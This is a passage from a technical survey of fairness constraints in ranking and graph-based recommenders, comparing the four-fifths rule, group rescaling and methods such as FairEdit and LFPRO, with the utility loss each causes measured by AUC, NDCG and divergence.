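Menon and Williamson give formulas for the thresholds when the operator wants only approximate fairness. For two groups of equal size and a target ratio of 0.8, their formulas imply that A's threshold rises four-fifths as much as B's falls. With a ratio of one, both move by the same amount. If the system does not know who belongs to which group, the optimal threshold varies from person to person and is higher for people whose other characteristics suggest that they probably belong to the favoured group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the analysis to ratio constraints on several groups,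 including combinations such as race and sex. But it compares each group's selection rate with that of the whole population, whereas the four-fifths rule compares it with that of the group with the highest rate.

All these results assume that the probabilities are correct and that the constraint equalises selection rates. Such a constraint gives the operator no reason to pass over a group's best candidates. A different constraint might require that the same share of those selected from each group turn out to be relevant. According to *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), it can then be optimal to select the people below a threshold in one group instead of those above it.

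Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared a single detention threshold with separate thresholds for Black and white defendants, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and keeping the share detained at 30%. The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, a p-rule of 0.45. When separate thresholds equalized the detention rates, 17% of those detained were people the single threshold would have released. An equal number of higher-risk defendants went free, and the estimated number of violent crimes by released defendants rose by 9%. When rates had to be equal only among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, these figures fell to 10% and 4%.

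### The part played by base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are relevant, which is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B in the example. With four places, equal selection rates require selecting two candidates from B. Only one candidate in B is relevant, so even a model that predicted every label correctly would have to select an irrelevant candidate.

Zhao's bound gives a general version of this argument. When the true values are labels of 0 and 1, the gap between the groups' averages is the gap between their base rates. For the eight candidates, if the scores have equal group averages, the two groups' average errors must add up to at least 0.5, while a perfect model without the constraint would make no errors. In Zhao's most extreme case, group membership and the true value coincide, so predictions that are independent of group cannot predict the true value. If the groups'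 true values have the same distribution, the bound is zero. Menon and Williamson reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no decisions. The loss in utility depends on how closely the features that predict the label also predict the group, and a constraint causes no loss if the unconstrained model already meets it.

For recommenders, the length of the list also matters. Suppose each group has 100 candidates, with the same base rates of 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. If the list has 100 places, equal selection rates force a perfect model to fill a quarter of them with irrelevant B candidates instead of relevant A candidates. If it has 40 places, the model can choose 20 relevant candidates from each group and make no mistakes. Equal selection rates also cause no mistakes in the LinkedIn example, where they require only 40 of the 32,000 qualified men.

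When the pool is large, different base rates do not by themselves make a short list worse. Enforcing a ratio of one can still lower predicted relevance, because the best 20 candidates in one group may have lower scores than the best 20 in the other. The size of that loss depends on the top of each group's score distribution, which the base rate describes poorly.

Equalizing selection rates can reduce utility even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues constructed two populations with the same average risk but more high-risk people in one. A single threshold detained more people from that population, so equal detention rates would have required separate thresholds and some loss of utility. A score p-rule of 1 does not rule out this problem, because it compares only the averages.

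Biased labels can also make the base rates in the data wrong. If B2's true probability of relevance were 0.60 rather than the model's 0.42, replacing A3 with B2 would lose no utility, and the calculated loss of 0.18 would be the error in the model's score. If the true probability were above 0.60, the swap would improve the list. The theorems on optimal thresholds cannot show whether the swap loses utility, because they assume the probabilities are correct.

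### A ratio does not fix the level

A system without a fixed number of places can reach a ratio of one at any selection rate. Similarly, if the total score can change, a score p-rule of 1 is possible at any average score. In the example, the operator could halve A's scores and leave B's unchanged, which would give a score p-rule of 1 with the same ranking as group rescaling and the same average change of 0.175. However, nobody in B would have a higher score than before, and if the scores were used as probabilities, the expected number of relevant candidates among the eight would fall from 4.2 to 2.8.

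The lending models in Nithin Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* are the clearest case. On loans from Lending Club, a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.778 times as often as those in the highest. Logistic regression, a simpler model, flagged them 1.832 times as often. The actual default rates differed by a factor of only 1.44, so both models exaggerated the difference.

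Narla then used a standard tool to choose a separate threshold for each income quartile. The ratios fell to 0.973 for gradient boosting and 0.992 for logistic regression, but gradient boosting's predicted default rate rose to about 40% in every quartile. Since only 20% of borrowers defaulted, at least half of the borrowers it flagged must have repaid.

The constraint may not have caused most of this rise, because the tool also changed how the thresholds were chosen. The original models flagged borrowers at the software's default threshold, a 50% probability of default. The tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters flagged and the share of other borrowers cleared. When 20% of borrowers default, this measure gives one defaulter as much weight as four borrowers who repay. Menon and Williamson's analysis implies that, without a fairness constraint,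 the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the default rate. A model would therefore flag anyone with more than a 20% chance of default, and the predicted default rate could rise sharply even without the constraint.

Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require thresholds that maximise balanced accuracy without the constraint, which the study did not test. The same problem affects its results for agricultural loans. With gradient boosting, the ratio between two types of business rose from 0.653 to 1.042, while the predicted default rate rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, compared with an actual rate of 5%. Although the ratio moved closer to one, the largest difference in predicted default rates between any two types of business more than tripled, from 0.009 to 0.031.

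The study's accuracy figures also combine the two effects. On data about law students, the constraint reduced the difference in selection rates by at least 96% for all three models tested. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting but by only one point for a random forest, another model built from decision trees. Without a baseline that maximises balanced accuracy, neither figure measures the accuracy lost to parity alone.

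## How utility loss and recommendation quality are measured

Utility loss is the distance between the constrained and unconstrained scores, so researchers can calculate it from the scores alone. To measure recommendation quality, they also need labels that show which items are relevant. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measured the utility loss from fairness constraints on PageRank, where there are no obvious labels. Krasanakis and colleagues note that the quality of an ordinary PageRank score depends on how one defines a node's importance. Most recommenders have some kind of label, such as clicks or past hires, so researchers can measure both utility loss and recommendation quality.

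### Distance from the unconstrained scores

The two common measures of distance are averages over all the items:

mean absolute error = average of |new score − old score|

mean relative error = average of |new score / old score − 1|

In the eight-candidate example, group rescaling to a score p-rule of 1 gives an absolute error of 0.175 and a relative error of 0.375, as the displacement formulas predict.

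Krasanakis and Papadopoulos prefer relative error because changes to low scores barely affect absolute error, and members of the protected group often have low scores. Suppose the groups are the same size and B's average score is a tenth of A's. Halving every score in B would add only a tenth as much absolute error as halving every score in A, but the same relative error. Absolute error could therefore be small even when a method badly distorts B's scores.

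Relative error is undefined when the original score is zero and can be very large when it is close to zero. In tests by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, one method's average relative error was 0.11 with one way of spreading scores through a network and 152.6 with another.

Relative error also penalises increases more than decreases, because a score can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any percentage. To reach a score p-rule of 1 in the example, the operator could halve A's scores, double B's, or use group rescaling, which lowers A's and raises B's. All three produce the same ranking and the same absolute error, but their relative errors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.375 respectively. A researcher choosing by relative error would halve A's scores, although a recruiter who saw only the list could not tell the three methods apart.

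Both errors depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all eight scores gives a relative error of 1 without changing the list at all. In their first paper on the subject, Krasanakis and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each set of scores by its highest value before comparing them. Krasanakis and colleagues later abandoned that approach because the result depends too heavily on the highest score, and because a few very high scores can dominate the comparison. They switched to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which treats each set of scores as shares of its total and adds up, over all items,

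new share × ln(new share / old share).

The divergence for the rescaled example is 0.059. Divergence adds two parts, one for the shift in the groups' shares and one for changes within the groups. Group rescaling makes the second part zero, so no other method can reach the same group shares with a smaller divergence. Relative error can be lower for a worse method, such as changing only the scores of A1 and B1, which drops the best candidate to sixth place. That change has a higher divergence, 0.159, so divergence seems the better guide here.

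### Finding the relevant items

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one averages 0.5. The example's four relevant and four irrelevant candidates form 16 pairs. Group rescaling to a score p-rule of 1 puts the irrelevant B2 ahead of the relevant A2 and A3, so 14 pairs remain in the right order and AUC falls from 1 to 0.875.

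Precision at k is the share of the first k items that are relevant. The rescaled top four contains B2 instead of A3, so precision at four falls from 1 to 0.75.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes order into account. It adds up the logarithmic exposure weights of the places that hold relevant items and divides by the highest total that any order could achieve. After rescaling, the relevant candidates are in places 1, 2, 4 and 5, so NDCG is 2.45/2.56, or 0.96. Researchers often count only the top places; *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026), for instance, gives every place after the 20th a weight of zero. *Scoring Is Not Enough* uses a more general version of the idea, in which relevance can be any number from 0 to 1 and the weights can take any values that never increase down the list.

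The table shows the results of group rescaling to score p-rules of 0.8 and 1.

| Measure | Unconstrained | Score p-rule 0.8 | Score p-rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.117 | 0.175 |
| Mean relative error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.875 |
| Precision at four | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| NDCG, all eight places | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
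| NDCG, first four places | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The apparent benefit of stopping at 0.8 depends on the measure. It halves the loss of AUC and more than halves the divergence, but precision at four is the same at either target, because B2 replaces A3 in both cases.

### Why the measures disagree

The distance measures count every change in a score, while the quality measures count only changes that move a relevant item past an irrelevant one. Lowering A3's score alone from 0.60 to 0.41 gives an absolute error of only 0.024. But A3 then ranks below A4 and B2, so AUC falls to 0.875, the same value as when rescaling changes all eight scores. Utility loss is therefore a poor substitute for recommendation quality when users see only a ranked list. It is more informative when other software uses the scores themselves.

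The quality measures can also give very different results for the same ranking, especially in large pools. Suppose 10 items out of 10,010 are relevant and the unconstrained model ranks them first. If a constraint places ten irrelevant items above them, AUC falls only from 1 to 0.999, because each relevant item still ranks above 9,990 of the 10,000 irrelevant ones. NDCG over the whole list falls from 1 to 0.55, and precision at ten falls from 1 to 0, so a user who looks at only ten items would see nothing relevant. AUC can still be useful if nobody knows how far down the list users will read, but a small loss of AUC does not show that a constraint has done little damage at the top.

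A single figure also hides changes in which group's relevant items receive attention. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* splits NDCG into contributions from different categories of item, which add up to the total. In the eight-candidate example, A's relevant candidates contribute 0.80 of the original NDCG of 1, and B1 contributes 0.20. After rescaling to a score p-rule of 1, the contributions are 0.57 and 0.39. The total falls by only 0.04, but A's contribution falls by 0.24 and B's rises by 0.20. This change might make little difference to a recruiter who reads the whole list, but it probably matters to the three relevant A candidates.

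### Checking the ratio on held-out items

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the known answers during training and checking whether the model ranks them highly. A model that had only memorised its training data would fail this test. The disparate impact ratio needs a similar check, because rescaling guarantees it only for the pool used to set the multipliers.

Suppose the recruiter already knows that B1 suits the job and wants recommendations from the other seven candidates. Rescaling all eight scores gives both groups an average of 0.525. Without B1, B's average drops to 0.35, and the score p-rule is 0.67. B1's score made up half of the group's total but doesn't help the three B candidates who still need a recommendation.

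Krasanakis and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in tests on 12 networks with eight ways of spreading scores. They used 10% to 30% of the nodes for training and measured AUC and the score p-rule only on the rest. On these held-out nodes, the score p-rule after group rescaling averaged 0.68, compared with about 0.52 for the unconstrained scores. It reached 0.8 in only about a third of the experiments. On a network of 333 Facebook users, with gender as the protected attribute, rescaling lowered the held-out p-rule from 0.89 to 0.41.

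The nodes already known to have a label probably cause some of this gap. The methods spread scores from these nodes to their neighbours, so the known nodes tend to have high scores themselves. In most of the 12 networks, all the nodes with the label belonged to the same group. Rescaling a group's scores to offset a few very high ones can leave the scores of its other members too low.

In their first paper, Krasanakis and colleagues calculated one p-rule for the whole network and another for the held-out nodes, and reported the lower of the two. Their hardest test used a network of 18,470 Twitter users, with political leaning as the protected attribute, and all the starting nodes had the same leaning. In this test, the reported p-rule for group rescaling was only 0.25 with personalised PageRank and 0.11 with a second method. They later reported only the held-out p-rule, after finding that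 it largely determined the combined figure.

An operator should therefore measure the ratio on the items the system can still recommend, and preferably calculate the multipliers from similar items too. Searches that involve only one group should be treated separately. *Scoring Is Not Enough* counts them as perfectly fair, which is reasonable for a single search, but many such searches can make the average look fairer than it should.

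### What offline tests leave out

An offline test uses past records, so it cannot show how people would respond to a different list. For example, a recruiter who finds one weak candidate among four might read further, distrust the system or not mind. When an item has no click, the user may have rejected it or never seen it. If the old system rarely showed items from group B, the records may not show which of them were relevant, which would make a constraint that moves them to the top look worse than it is.

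The harm that item fairness does to users depends on how the utility loss is distributed as well as on its average. If average NDCG over 1,000 users drops from 0.50 to 0.49, every user might have lost 0.01, or 20 users might have dropped from 0.50 to zero while the rest lost nothing. The second case is plausible in principle, because a constraint changes recommendations most for users whose interests lie almost entirely in one group of items.

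Long-run effects could increase or reduce the utility loss. Recommendations produce the clicks and hiring records used to train later models. If more B candidates get interviews, the model may learn to tell which are good, and later lists may improve. But a constraint could also drive away users who get worse recommendations, or give sellers in a favoured group less reason to improve their products. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos deliberately measured one kind of score-spreading in isolation and left tests in particular applications to future work. Their utility-loss figures measure changes in scores but not how people respond to them.

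### When the labels undervalue a group

Past recruiters may have been wrong to label B2 irrelevant. According to their labels, rescaling lowers AUC from 1 to 0.875. If B2 is relevant, rescaling raises AUC from 0.93 to 1, because the unconstrained list ranks A4 above B2. Testing on held-out labels would not reveal that the measured loss was an improvement, because those labels came from the same recruiters.

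*Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2023) studies how much true value a constraint can recover. In its model, each item has a true value that the platform cannot see and an observed value that may be distorted for the item's whole group. For example, if a fifth of users give every film with a female lead the lowest rating, 1, a film that deserves a 4 will average 3.4.

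In the simplest case, a list's value is the sum of its items' values. Bias that multiplies every value in a group by the same factor does not change the order within the group, so the platform can give each group places in proportion to its size and fill them with the group's highest-scored items. Earlier work found that the resulting list is close to the best possible if it is long and true value does not differ systematically between the groups.

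Mehrotra and Vishnoi consider lists in which similar items add diminishing value, a property called submodularity. For example, a tenth action film usually adds less to a list than the first. They model this by adding up the item values in each category, applying a function that grows more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each total, and adding the results. Amazon Music and Spotify have used or tested functions of this kind.

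For these lists they prove that capping each group's places, either at a fixed share of the list or at a multiple of the group's share of all items, cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible true value. Such constraints include proportional representation and, if the caps are tight, the four-fifths rule. For any constraint of this kind and any fraction ε, however small, there is a case in which the list with the highest observed value among those that meet the constraint has, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than ε times the best possible true value.

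In a simplified example of how this can happen, a platform has 100 places to fill with action films and comedies, each with a true value of 1. The list is worth the square root of the number of action films plus a tenth of the square root of the number of comedies. The best list, with 99 action films and one comedy, is worth 10.05. A tenth of the films belong to group 1, whose values the platform measures correctly. The rest belong to group 2, whose values it measures at a thousandth of their true level.

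Equal selection rates give group 1 ten places and group 2 the other 90. The platform fills group 1's places with action films. The observed values then make the action category look well stocked and comedy look almost empty, so the platform gives all 90 of group 2's places to comedies. The list's value is only 4.11, or 41% of the best.

The best list could have met the same constraint with the same split of ten films from group 1 and 90 from group 2. The failure comes from using biased values to choose within the constraint. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's algorithm avoids this by using only the group with reliable values to decide how many places each category should have. It then fills each category in proportion to the groups' sizes. They prove that the result is nearly the best possible on long lists if each item belongs to a single category. But the length the proof requires grows with the eighth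 power of the number of categories, so the proof is of little use for a playlist of 50 songs. The evidence for short lists comes from simulations of choosing 50 songs from 250, in which the algorithm kept more than 95% of the true value, while ignoring the bias lost up to 15%.

They also tested the algorithm on films from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings. They guessed lead actors' genders from their names, which gave 6,612 films with male leads and 1,990 with other leads. MovieLens scores how strongly each film belongs to a genre. In action, adventure, crime, western and war films, these scores averaged two to three times as high for films with male leads as for the others. Users' ratings of the two sets of films differed by at most 6% in any genre.

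Mehrotra and Vishnoi used the genre scores to select lists of 50 to 200 films for all 31 combinations of the five genres, and judged the lists by users' average ratings. Their algorithm beat both an unconstrained method and ordinary proportional representation by at least 3% in 14 combinations, was within 1% of one of them in 13, and was up to 2% worse than the unconstrained method in the other four.

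This is modest evidence that correcting for bias can improve a list, and weaker evidence that the genre scores were biased. A film can be popular without being much of an action film, so similar ratings don't show that the genre scores should have been similar. The ratings may be biased too. Mehrotra and Vishnoi mention that users who objected to the female cast of the 2016 *Ghostbusters* remake lowered its rating.

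### When the model knows less about one group

A model can disadvantage a group even if its probabilities are correct on average. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest 1%. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. About 200 of the minority applicants are qualified, but staff will review none of them if they start with the highest probabilities and stop when the class is full.

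Equal selection rates can still leave qualified minority applicants much less likely to be reviewed than qualified majority applicants. If staff can review 1,000 files, equal rates mean 833 from the majority and 167 from the minority. Staff would see about 76% of the qualified majority applicants but only 8% of the qualified minority applicants, because the model can identify qualified applicants in the majority but not in the minority.

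Rastogi and Joachims propose that a ranked list should include roughly the same share of each group's relevant candidates wherever the reader stops. In the college example, this would mean reviewing about 355 majority files and 645 minority files, and finding 32% of the qualified applicants in each group. Staff would expect to find only 384 qualified applicants, compared with 767 under equal selection rates and 900 without a constraint.

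This criterion can conflict with the four-fifths rule. In a smaller medical-trial example, group A has 17 candidates and group B has eight, and the model predicts an expected four eligible people in each. Rastogi and Joachims's method fills four places with two candidates from each group. The selection rates are 2/17 and 2/8, a ratio of 0.47, so the list fails the four-fifths rule to group A's disadvantage. The list is expected to contain 3.0 eligible people, compared with 3.3 for the unconstrained ranking and 3.2 for one that follows group size.

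The utility loss was lower in their simulations, which used about 30 candidates in each group and measured how much better each ranking was than a random order. When the model's predictions were much less certain for one group, their method lost 14% of the unconstrained ranking's advantage over a random order, and selection in proportion to group size lost 17%. When the predictions were almost equally certain for both groups, each method lost 1% or less. Better information about the group with less certain predictions can therefore reduce the utility loss from either constraint.

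Rastogi and Joachims assume that the probabilities are correct within each group and that human reviewers make no biased decisions, so these losses are real in the short run, unlike losses that come from biased labels. They argue that the group about which the model has the least information should not bear most of the resulting harm. They also expect a later benefit, because reviewing more people from that group produces the data needed to improve the model.

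### Evidence that labels are biased

Dismissing a measured utility loss as an effect of biased labels requires evidence of the bias. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's theory doesn't provide that evidence, because it assumes that true value does not differ systematically between the groups. Under that assumption, a large gap in observed values must come from bias, and closing the gap corrects an error. In a real pool, the groups may differ in experience or training, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference in value.

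Label errors can also understate the damage from rescaling. If A4 were the candidate whom past recruiters had misjudged, the true AUC after rescaling would be 0.80, lower than the measured 0.875.

Better evidence would come from a source that does not share the suspected bias. An employer could interview a random sample of candidates just below the cut-off in both groups, without telling the interviewers how the model had scored them. It could also check whether people added to the list by the constraint later performed as well as those just above the old cut-off. If they did, much of the measured loss was probably not real. Performance reviews may reflect the same prejudice as the original labels, so an objective outcome such as sales or completed training would be more convincing where one exists.

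Without such evidence, an operator can still work out how large the bias would have to be for a swap to be made without losing utility. In the earlier pool of 2,000 candidates, the last swap needed to reach a selection ratio of 0.8 removes an A candidate who scores about 0.56 and adds a B candidate who scores about 0.44. The B candidate's true chance of being relevant would have to be 25% higher than the score for that swap to leave utility unchanged. At a ratio of one, the scores in the last swap are 0.60 and 0.40, and the B candidate's true chance would have to be 50% higher than the score.

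## Methods and tests on graph-based recommenders

Much of the evidence on the score p-rule, the ratio of the groups' average scores, comes from recommenders that work on a network of friendships, citations or joint purchases. These recommenders start from a few nodes known to belong to a community, such as users interested in cooking, and look for other nodes closely linked to them. An operator can try to raise the ratio by changing the recommender's starting values, the links it follows or the scores it produces.

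### How scores spread through a network

Each known member gets a starting value of 1 and every other node gets 0. The nodes then pass their values to their neighbours, over and over, so that after n rounds the values have travelled n links. A graph filter adds up the results of all the rounds, with a weight for each distance. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos use two families of filter:

- Personalised PageRank gives distance n a weight of (1 − a)aⁿ. It describes a random walker who returns to a known member with probability 1 − a at each step.
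- A heat kernel gives distance n a weight of e⁻ᵗtⁿ/n!, so the average distance is t links.

In column normalisation, a node splits its value equally among its neighbours. With symmetric normalisation, the amount each neighbour receives also depends on how many links that neighbour has.

A simple model shows how these filters produce disparity. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, all the known members are in A, and every node has a share h of its links within its own group. After n links, A's share of the total score exceeds B's by (2h − 1)ⁿ. Averaging this lead over all distances, with the filter's weights, gives

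y = (1 − a) / (1 − a(2h − 1)) for personalised PageRank, and

y = e^(−2t(1 − h)) for a heat kernel.

The score p-rule is then (1 − y)/(1 + y).

| Filter | Weight on distances 0 and 1 | p-rule, half the links within the group | p-rule, 90% within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat kernel, t = 1 | 74% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Heat kernel, t = 3 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Personalised PageRank, a = 0.85 | 28% | 0.74 | 0.36 |
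| Personalised PageRank, a = 0.90 | 19% | 0.82 | 0.47 |

If half the known members were in each group, every p-rule in the table would be 1. In this model, links within groups therefore lower the p-rule only when the known members are skewed towards one group, but they then make the effect of that skew much worse. Small samples of known members can easily be skewed by chance. In the experiments by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, the four filters ranked in the same order as in the last column, but the differences were smaller. With column normalisation, the average p-rule ranged from 0.479 for the heat kernel with t = 1 to 0.625 for personalised PageRank with a = 0.90.

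Real networks are rarely as symmetrical as this model. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found that left-leaning political blogs made up 48% of one network but received 33% of the ordinary PageRank, which gives a score p-rule of 0.53. The right-leaning blogs received a larger share of the score because they linked more to their own side.

Parity over a whole network can also hide large disparities in individual recommendations. In a network of 92 books on US politics, linked by joint purchases, left-leaning books were 47% of the nodes and received 46% of the ordinary PageRank. But they usually received 80% to 100% of the score when the random walk started from a single left-leaning book, and usually less than 20% when it started from one of the other books.

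### Changing the starting values

Fairness-sensitive PageRank, one of the methods of Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues, changes where the random walk restarts but keeps the links unchanged. The protected group's share of the total score is an average of the shares it would receive if the walk always restarted at a single node, weighted by the restart probabilities. The method can therefore reach a target share φ only if restarting at at least one node gives the group φ or more and restarting at at least one gives it φ or less. Among the restart probabilities that reach the target, it picks those that minimise the squared distance between the new scores and the original ones.

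The method worked well on the book network, where many nodes favoured each side. On a network of 13,015 computer scientists linked by joint papers, the loss was close to the smallest possible when the target share of the score for women was at most 30%, but it rose steeply from 40%. Very few authors gave women more than 40% of the score, so the method had to put nearly all the restart probability on those few.

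These targets went well beyond parity. Women were 17% of the authors and already received 16% of the PageRank, which gives a p-rule of 0.93 for scores. With a target of 30%, their average score would be about twice the men's, and the p-rule would fall to 0.48, with men as the disadvantaged group. The steep losses on this network therefore result from a large deliberate boost to women's scores, and are weak evidence of how much utility would be lost under the four-fifths rule.

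Fairness-sensitive PageRank sets a separate restart probability for every node. Krasanakis and colleagues wanted far fewer adjustable numbers, because a method with one for each node can reach parity over the whole network without reaching it among the nodes still to be recommended. Their 2021 method, FairEdit, first runs the filter normally. For each node it takes the starting value q and the gap d between q and the node's score, with the scores scaled to a maximum of 1. The new starting value is

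a₀q + a·e^(−bd) + (1 − a)·e^(bd).

The numbers a and b can differ between the two groups, so there are five numbers to set, including a₀. With a = 0 and b = 1, a protected node that is not a known member now starts at about 2.72 if its original score was close to the maximum, and at about 1 if it was close to zero. The filter then spreads the new values as usual. A search adjusts the five numbers to raise the p-rule while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original scores low. An earlier version from 2020 had no a₀ term and used the signed difference instead of the gap.

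Editing the starting values doesn't change how the filter spreads scores, so nodes with similar links should still get similar scores. But the operator must run the filter many times to find good values.

### Changing the links

Locally fair PageRank, also from Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues, makes every node send a share φ of its score to the protected group. Suppose a node has one protected neighbour and four others, and φ is one half. In the simplest version, the protected neighbour gets half the score and each of the others gets an eighth. Another version gives each of the five neighbours an eighth and sends the remaining three-eighths to protected nodes elsewhere in the network. It can divide this remainder equally, in proportion to the original PageRank, or in the way that minimises the squared loss.

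Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that recommendations from every possible starting node give the protected group a share φ if and only if every node follows this rule. The share excludes the score from the restarts themselves, which always goes to the starting node's own group. This is a much stronger guarantee than parity over the whole network, and it suits a recommender that starts from different nodes for different users. But it greatly reduces utility where most links stay within a group. On the book network, fairness-sensitive PageRank came close to the smallest possible utility loss, while the simplest locally fair version lost a lot because it heavily promoted the few books that connected the two sides.

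In the original author ranking, the highest-ranked woman was 22nd. With a target of 30%, fairness-sensitive PageRank put one woman in the top ten, while the simplest locally fair version put five there and moved the database researcher Jennifer Widom from 38th place to third.

FairWalk, an older method of reweighting links, makes each node divide its score equally between its protected neighbours and the rest. This doesn't work for a node whose neighbours all belong to one group. Locally fair PageRank handles that case by sending part of the node's score elsewhere. When Krasanakis and colleagues tried FairWalk on 12 networks, the average p-rule fell from 0.52 to 0.47. They attribute the drop to protected nodes clustering together, which left most nodes with neighbours from only one group.

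### Changing the finished scores

Group rescaling needs no further runs of the filter. A second way to change finished scores is to subtract the same amount from every node in the favoured group and add an equal amount to every node in the other. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues use this to calculate the smallest squared loss that any method could achieve. If a node's score would drop below zero, it stops at zero and the others make up the difference. The later studies seem to test this procedure under the name LFPRO.

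In the eight-candidate example, it takes 0.175 from each A candidate and gives 0.175 to each B candidate. AUC, the chance that a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one, falls from 1 to 0.94. Group rescaling lowers AUC further, to 0.875.

LFPRO usually does worse than rescaling on networks, probably because most nodes have scores close to zero. Adding a fixed amount to one of these scores can lift the node above hundreds of others, while subtracting a fixed amount from the favoured group's scores can leave much of that group tied at zero. FairRARI, Kariotakis and Konar's 2026 method, avoided these zeros in their test.

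### Training a network to choose the starting values

The 2023 method of Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, NSGFF, combines edited starting values with group rescaling. It works as follows:

1. Run the filter from the known members to get the original scores.
2. Give a small neural network each node's starting value, original score and group, and let it produce a new starting value.
3. Spread the new values with the same filter.
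4. Rescale the groups so that the score p-rule is exactly 1.
5. Measure the average relative change from the original scores, adjust the neural network to reduce it, and repeat from step 2 until 100 rounds have brought no improvement.

Because step 4 guarantees parity, training only has to minimize the change. The neural network is tiny, with layers five or six units wide, but the operator has to train a new one for every set of known members.

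If the neural network returned its starting values, NSGFF would give the same result as group rescaling. In principle, it can therefore always do at least as well as rescaling on the loss it minimises. If its loss is higher, the search has stopped at a poor solution.

### When all the known members are in one group

In 2020, Krasanakis and colleagues compared rescaling, LFPRO and edited starting values on three social networks. Two were small groups of Facebook friends, with gender as the protected attribute and an education label to predict. The third was the Twitter network, linked by retweets, with political leaning as the protected attribute. The p-rules they report are the lower of the whole-network and held-back figures.

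With randomly chosen starting members, the Facebook networks already had p-rules of 0.83 to 0.92, so they met the four-fifths rule without correction. Rescaling raised the p-rules slightly and lowered AUC by at most 0.01. But the unconstrained AUC was only 0.53 to 0.56, hardly better than a random order, so there was little ranking quality to lose.

The next test used no starting members from one of the groups. The table gives the AUC for personalised PageRank, followed by the p-rule.

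| Method | Facebook, 347 users | Facebook, 170 users | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.53, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.58, 0 |
| Group rescaling | 0.51, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.25 |
| LFPRO | 0.51, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.53 |
| Edited starting values, target 1 | 0.53, 0.95 | 0.52, 0.93 | 0.49, 0.93 |
| Edited starting values, target 0.8 | 0.52, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.53, 0.80 |

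Only editing the starting values achieved a p-rule of 0.8. Rescaling had little effect on the Facebook networks because parity across all nodes did not carry over to the held-out nodes. The heat kernel produced larger disparities on Facebook, with p-rules of 0.37 and 0.39. Editing the starting values raised both to at least 0.81, but AUC fell to as low as 0.47.

The Twitter data had no separate label to predict, so Krasanakis and colleagues used political leaning as both the sensitive attribute and the label, which put quality in direct conflict with parity. All the relevant users were in one group, so a perfect recommender would have a p-rule of zero. If the two groups had identical score distributions, AUC would be 0.5. The drop in AUC from 0.58 to 0.49 follows almost entirely from this choice of label, so an operator could learn little from it about a job site where both groups include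 suitable candidates.

Equalizing averages can push AUC well below 0.5. One variant first divided each node's score by the score it would have had if every node were a starting member. This correction, called the sweep ratio, removes the advantage of well-connected nodes. On Twitter, the variant reached a p-rule of 0.96 but an AUC of 0.27, so it ranked the irrelevant user above the relevant one in almost three out of four pairs.

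### Aiming for 0.8 instead of 1

The 2021 study by Krasanakis and colleagues covered 12 networks, ranging in size from 170 Facebook users to 978,488 computer science authors. Others linked products bought together, papers on diabetes, and pieces of software that call one another. The researchers measured AUC and the p-rule on held-out nodes. They ran FairEdit with two objectives, one that rewarded increases in the p-rule up to 1 and one that rewarded them only up to 0.8. The table gives averages over all 12 networks and four filters, without the sweep ratio.

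| Method | AUC | p-rule | Tests with a p-rule of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.76 | 0.52 | 21% |
| Group rescaling | 0.73 | 0.68 | 33% |
| LFPRO | 0.67 | 0.83 | 75% |
| FairEdit, target 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 88% |
| FairEdit, target 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 90% |

Using a target of 0.8 instead of 1 roughly halved FairEdit's loss of AUC, from 0.07 to 0.04. The difference was larger with the sweep ratio, where AUC fell from 0.77 without the constraint to 0.76 with a target of 0.8 and to 0.70 with a target of 1. The loss of 0.01 for an average p-rule of 0.88 is the most encouraging result in these studies, but it comes from a single combination of method and filter correction. The two objectives also weighted fairness differently, so the target may not explain the whole difference.

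The averages also depend on an unusual choice of groups. In eight of the 12 networks, all the relevant nodes belonged to one group. Most of these networks had no sensitive attribute, so the researchers treated a second community as the protected group. In one of them, a network of 76,137 Java libraries, the aim was to find the 185 libraries of one project while protecting the 488 libraries of another.

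AUC barely reflects the harm in such a case. Even if rescaling moved all 488 protected libraries above every relevant one, AUC would fall by only 0.006, although a programmer who read the first ten results would find nothing relevant. Krasanakis and colleagues did not measure quality at the top of the list, so users who read only a few recommendations may suffer large losses even though the average losses are small.

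### The loss of AUC at full parity

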